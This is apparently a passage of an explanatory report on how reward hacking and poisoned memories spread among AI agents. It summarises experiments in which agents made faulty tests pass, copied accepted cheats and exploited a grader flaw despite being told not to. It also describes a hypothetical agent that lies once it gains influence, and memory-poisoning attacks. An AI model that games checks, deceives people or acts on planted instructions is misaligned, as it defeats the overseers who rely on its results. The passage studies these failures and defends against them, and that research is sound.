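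A payment can also be a training reward, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. Luo and colleagues used payouts similarly, but instead of training the language models, they trained a small network for each one to decide how much it stakes. The theory then describes what training should produce if it finds the best policy. It doesn't guarantee that a model will stay honest if, once deployed, it has an interest in the outcome that it didn't have in training.

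Finally, a high score can earn an agent more work or more influence over later decisions, which gives an agent that wants influence a new selection benefit. Audited Pivot Scoring's guarantee covers only single rounds and assumes that agents ignore later ones. An agent that plans ahead could report accurately on minor questions until it gains influence, then lie about the one decision it cares about.

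Every guarantee that agents will report honestly assumes that they maximise the payment, but measuring their accuracy doesn't require that assumption. A Brier score based on independent checks shows how accurate an agent's reports were even if the agent is unaware of the score, and random audits give a fair sample of its work. If the supplier company's agents are fixed models that aren't trained on their scores, the company should use the scores to decide which reports to check, and not expect them to make the agents more honest. It can also remove the selection benefit by having software choose findings for the summary without using the agents' own confidence.

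## Containing bad practice once other agents have seen it

Every payment rule in the previous section depends on a check, and checks can be faulty. Suppose the supplier company's software accepts any entry that links to a document, whether or not the document supports the claim. The deliveries agent attaches an unrelated invoice to a guess about supplier B, and the store labels the entry "accepted". The other agents can now read a false claim and see that attaching any document is enough to get an entry accepted. Deleting the entry removes the claim, but agents that have read it may still attach unrelated documents to their own entries.

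### What agents do after seeing a cheat

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets a passing result by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how it spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. (An agent that worked through several rounds counts once per round.)

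Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. Agents had instructions not to change or bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent was honest if it submitted correct code that failed the test or reported that the test was faulty, and it cheated if it made the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

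Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because cheats passed these tests and correct solutions failed, the labels were the wrong way round.

Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In live teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

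Once the live teams' records contained submissions, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since cheats would appear first where cheating was most tempting. Vaid's later experiments avoid this by planting the record and changing one feature at a time:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
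|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Every OpenAI model tested and two small open models cheated more when they could see an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A company should test its own models on its own tasks, including retries, rather than choose a supplier of models based on this result. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small coding models until they cheated, then showed their code to other models as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the more contagious kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of submissions, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 copied it in under 1%. The two studies used different model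 versions and different cheats, and in Hu and colleagues' tasks a correct solution could pass. But when GPT-5.5 could retry tasks where its first attempt had failed, it went on to cheat 14.5% of the time after seeing three examples and 24.9% after seeing ten.

### Permission or method

Agents that see an accepted cheat may infer from its label that the team permits it, or learn from its code how to pass a test that honest work can't pass. A company can withdraw permission by changing the label, but it has to hide the code to withhold the method.

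In several experiments, Vaid started from a record that showed an accepted cheat and made one change. These results are for gpt-5.6-luna, which ran about 80% of the agents in the study:

| Change to the record or instructions | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the sentence explaining what gets accepted | 96% | 81% |
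| Add a note admitting that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Add an honest agent's note explaining why it stopped | 96% | 93% |

The code was the same before and after each change, so the reductions support the permission explanation. So does the finding that 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading only the acceptance sentence, without seeing anyone else's code. The visible test file already contained the answer they needed to return. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision.

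Vaid also looked for signs that Llama-3.1-8B internally represented cheating as allowed, using a probe, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed, agents scored 0.49 when they saw a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when they saw the same cheat without the label. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little evidence.

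Permission can't be the whole explanation, because 68% of agents still cheated after the reversal, and most copied a cheat that software had labelled "rejected". In another experiment, a reviewer agent read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid lists no comparison group that saw an empty record in this experiment, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway.

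Even a record of honest work can prompt cheating if it shows that work failing. When agents saw six teammates' correct solutions fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of the agents with an empty record. The agents who cheated had not seen an approved cheat or a method for cheating.

The evidence is consistent with the label having a large effect and the example having a separate effect. Changing the label is worth doing, but a large problem remains if the code stays visible. The audit line may also work partly by deterrence, because it mentioned a penalty as well as the reversal.

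Hiding the code comes too late for an agent that has already read it. Vaid gave agents two problems in one conversation, the second with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Restarting agents may therefore remove most of the effect, though the notes they inherit also need checking.

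### When warnings work

Vaid also had honest agents post warnings in a team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels on the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no warning was posted, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

Warnings worked much less well once the record had marked the cheat as accepted. With the same warning, the cheating rate was 20% when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was already marked as accepted. In the second case, an honest agent's warning contradicts what looks like a decision by the system. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made almost no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 without), so an auditor who searches only for agents that promote bad practice would miss most of the influence.

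A warning given in advance may work better still. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents who adopt them to spread them further. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread an idea such as whale conservation or the supremacy of AI over humans. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the other agents' instructions made those agents almost immune.

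Advance instructions don't always help, however. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had a rule against cheating, and it didn't work. The rule described what the agent must not do, while Papadopoulos and colleagues warned agents about what other agents might send them. That difference could explain why only the warning worked, but nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same task. A company could include both a rule, such as "link a document that supports the claim", and a warning, such as "an accepted entry may still break this rule".

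### How far one cheat spreads

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organisation. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code, either silently or with warnings.

On one problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When the honest agents gave warnings, 12% cheated after three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. Cheating reached more agents when links were random (34%) than when agents' neighbours were also linked to each other (26%), but the experiment was too small to support a firm conclusion about this difference.

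On the other problem given to the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although a planted cheater was there too. The 30% figure comes from a single programming problem, so a company can't use it to predict how fast bad practice would spread through its own agents.

Hu and colleagues offer a way to think about why some cheats spread and others die out. In their model, each new agent reads $k$ earlier submissions that passed the check. Let $x_t$ be the share of those submissions that are cheats in round $t$, $\theta_1$ the chance that an agent produces a successful cheat after seeing exactly one, and $u_0$ its chance of passing honestly when it sees none. If cheats are rare, an agent meets one with probability of about $kx_t$, so it produces a new cheat with probability of about $kx_t\theta_1$. Dividing by the rate at which submissions pass gives the new share:

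$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Suppose agents read five examples and copy a lone cheat among them 10% of the time. If they can pass honestly 80% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and the cheat dies out. If the task is harder and they pass honestly only 30% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 1.67, and the cheat spreads because there is less honest work to dilute it.

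Deleting cheats lowers $x_t$, but if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, any cheat that the company misses can spread again. Correcting the check stops cheats from passing, so they no longer enter the pool of examples. Deleting every known cheat wouldn't be enough either, because Vaid's first-round results contradict the model's assumption that agents never cheat without an example.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, cheating continued in several chains of agents after the original cheater had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. The later versions could also influence models that had resisted the original. After seeing ten of them, Llama-3.3-70B cheated on 38% of the tasks it had first failed, compared with none after ten from the original source. An auditor who looks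 only for exact copies of the first bad entry will miss these later versions.

### A flawed grader and 100 agents

A run at Google DeepMind shows how this can happen without a planted cheater. Paglieri and colleagues gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a form that software could check. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library (Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). Every submission that passed the grader went into the library automatically. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and said that the system would detect it if they did.

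After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass without a real proof. Others found its submissions in the library, worked out what it had done and did the same. Within another 27 minutes, the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

Nine agents used the flaw without hesitation, and five did so after first refusing. Another 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed. Some objectors examined the library, warned others privately or on the message board, and filed bug reports, sometimes with proposed fixes. One confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it and left the run.

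The objections didn't stop the cheating. Nobody read the feedback channel during the run, and agents had no way to dispute a result or remove a false proof. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem also locked permanently once an agent submitted a passing answer, so honest agents lost problems they were still working on. One agent saw others go unpunished and reasoned that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

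Vaid's experiments suggest that the objectors also failed because the grader had accepted the false proofs before anyone could warn about them. The DeepMind run is consistent with that but can't confirm it, because the acceptance, the competition for problems and the unread complaints all occurred together. Researchers would have to change one at a time to separate their effects. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't identify the cause.

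The proportions can't be used to predict how other systems will behave either. All 100 agents were copies of one model reacting to the same events, so they aren't 100 independent tests of how often agents cheat or object. Many of the 62 that never noticed might have cheated or objected if the problems had lasted longer.

### Stored content that comes back

A test that finds no problems straight after an incident can be misleading. Techno-Science describes an experiment in which researchers ran eight small virtual worlds for 16 days, each with ten agents that could use tools, talk and keep memories. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information and exposed agents' private memories to others. None of the eight worlds withstood all three attacks.

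Some agents recognised malicious content and warned their neighbours, then continued to interact with it. In one case, agents that had stored a malicious address visited it again about 46 hours later. A test on the day of the attack would have missed the return, but a single observation doesn't show how long agents usually take to act on stored content. In every world affected by false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it.

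*AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher's account in Homeland Security Newswire, describes 2,614 simulated attacks. Some of them, including gradual changes and instructions that waited for a trigger, looked normal at each step and became visible only in later interactions. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, finds that they rarely examine stored memories as carefully as new input. An agent that would question a suspicious message when it arrives may later trust the same text because it comes from its own notes.

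Stored content is also hard to remove. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in agents' memories and later asked the agents to clean up, without saying which entries were bad. Averaged over 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, the agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the useful memories that the test required in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The combined rate ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the combination. These were agents' own memories, and a company that knows which entry to remove from a shared store should find the job easier. But even explicit deletion can fail. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial agents, found that all five could still reveal some information after it was deleted.

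### A response order

When a company finds an accepted entry that teaches bad practice, it can respond in five steps. The last column shows how far experiments support each one.

| Step | What the supplier company does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the entry from view | Hides the entry, keeps a copy that agents can't read, and restarts the agents that read it | **Not tested** for hiding a cheat; restarting is **partly tested** |
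| 2. Correct the acceptance rule | Checks that each linked document supports its claim, and marks the old acceptance as reversed | Reversal is **tested** and helps; a corrected rule is **not tested** on agents that have already seen a cheat |
| 3. Warn readers | Tells agents which check failed and what the rule requires | **Tested**; strong before acceptance, weak after it |
| 4. Find derived work | Follows the provenance to notes, plans and drafts that used the entry or the shortcut | Spread to later work is **tested**; finding and removing that work is **not** |
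| 5. Retest later | Gives agents similar tasks after some days, with the old shortcut apparently available | Delayed effects are **observed**; no study compares retest schedules |

No experiment has tested the five steps together, so their order is a judgement, based mainly on stopping new exposure before dealing with old exposure.

The first two steps, hiding and correcting, should happen almost together, because a flawed check will keep accepting new bad examples while the company deletes old ones. If correcting the check takes time, the company can stop labelling anything as accepted until it is fixed. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. For the supplier team, the equivalent is to check the source in a way the agents can't see or influence.

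A reviewer agent can help at this stage. In Hu and colleagues' tests, separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but even the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed check, so the supplier company shouldn't show its reviewer the "accepted" label. Asking agents to review their own code reduced cheating in every model tested but seldom eliminated it.

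A warning should name the faulty check and the rule, as Vaid's did, and leave out how to exploit the check. In the DeepMind run, one public warning also named the method, which could have taught it to agents that hadn't noticed. Two separate warnings worked better than one in Vaid's experiment, so the company could put one in the agents' instructions and another in the team's messages. The company should also say openly that it has reversed the cheat's acceptance, because a warning alone did little once the cheat was accepted.

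The search has to cover work derived from the original entry as well as copies of it. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained to cheat as programmers also put cheats into written plans, which other agents then carried out. Cheating can also earn an agent a good reputation. Several agents that assigned tasks chose a cheating programmer more often than an honest version of the same model, because they could see its record of passes. The supplier company should therefore recalculate any scores that the deliveries agent earned through the faulty check. Microsoft researchers note that information can pass through chains of agents that don't know where it came from, so tracing can be difficult even with good records.

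The company should repeat the test after the agents have saved and reloaded their memories as they normally would, and compare the results with those of fresh agents on a clean store. It also needs to run enough tests to rule out a low rate of the old shortcut. If none of 30 independent tests shows the shortcut, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

### Open channels or less communication

The evidence on spread seems to favour giving agents fewer ways to read one another's work. In Vaid's networks, agents without a cheating neighbour almost never cheated. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent. In the DeepMind run, the automatic library shared one agent's discovery with all the others as an example within minutes.

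But the same library let honest agents discover the fraud, and they needed the message board to warn others. Warnings were also among the most effective measures in Vaid's experiments. Cutting communication would have removed the warnings along with the cheats, and the agents might have found another way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did with a package cache and a public wiki. Clark and the DeepMind researchers therefore favour official channels that people can monitor. The DeepMind researchers would also add ways to settle disputes and penalties that increase with repeated violations.

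None of these studies compares monitored channels with restricted ones, and a channel that nobody reads in time offers little protection. The evidence best supports treating unchecked work and objections differently. A designer can hold back new work until it passes a reliable check, while letting agents post objections immediately. An objection could also automatically pause an entry until a person or a trusted program has looked at it. This would have been useful in one run, where every remaining problem was used up in 27 minutes.

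An agent with a stake in the result could misuse this power. For example, the deliveries agent could object to every entry that favours supplier A and use the pause to keep true evidence from the others. Microsoft's researchers describe a related danger, in which an attacker takes over the way agents check one another's claims and uses it to reinforce falsehoods. Each objection should therefore include its author's name and a reason that someone can check, and the pause should end after a fixed time unless the check supports the objection.
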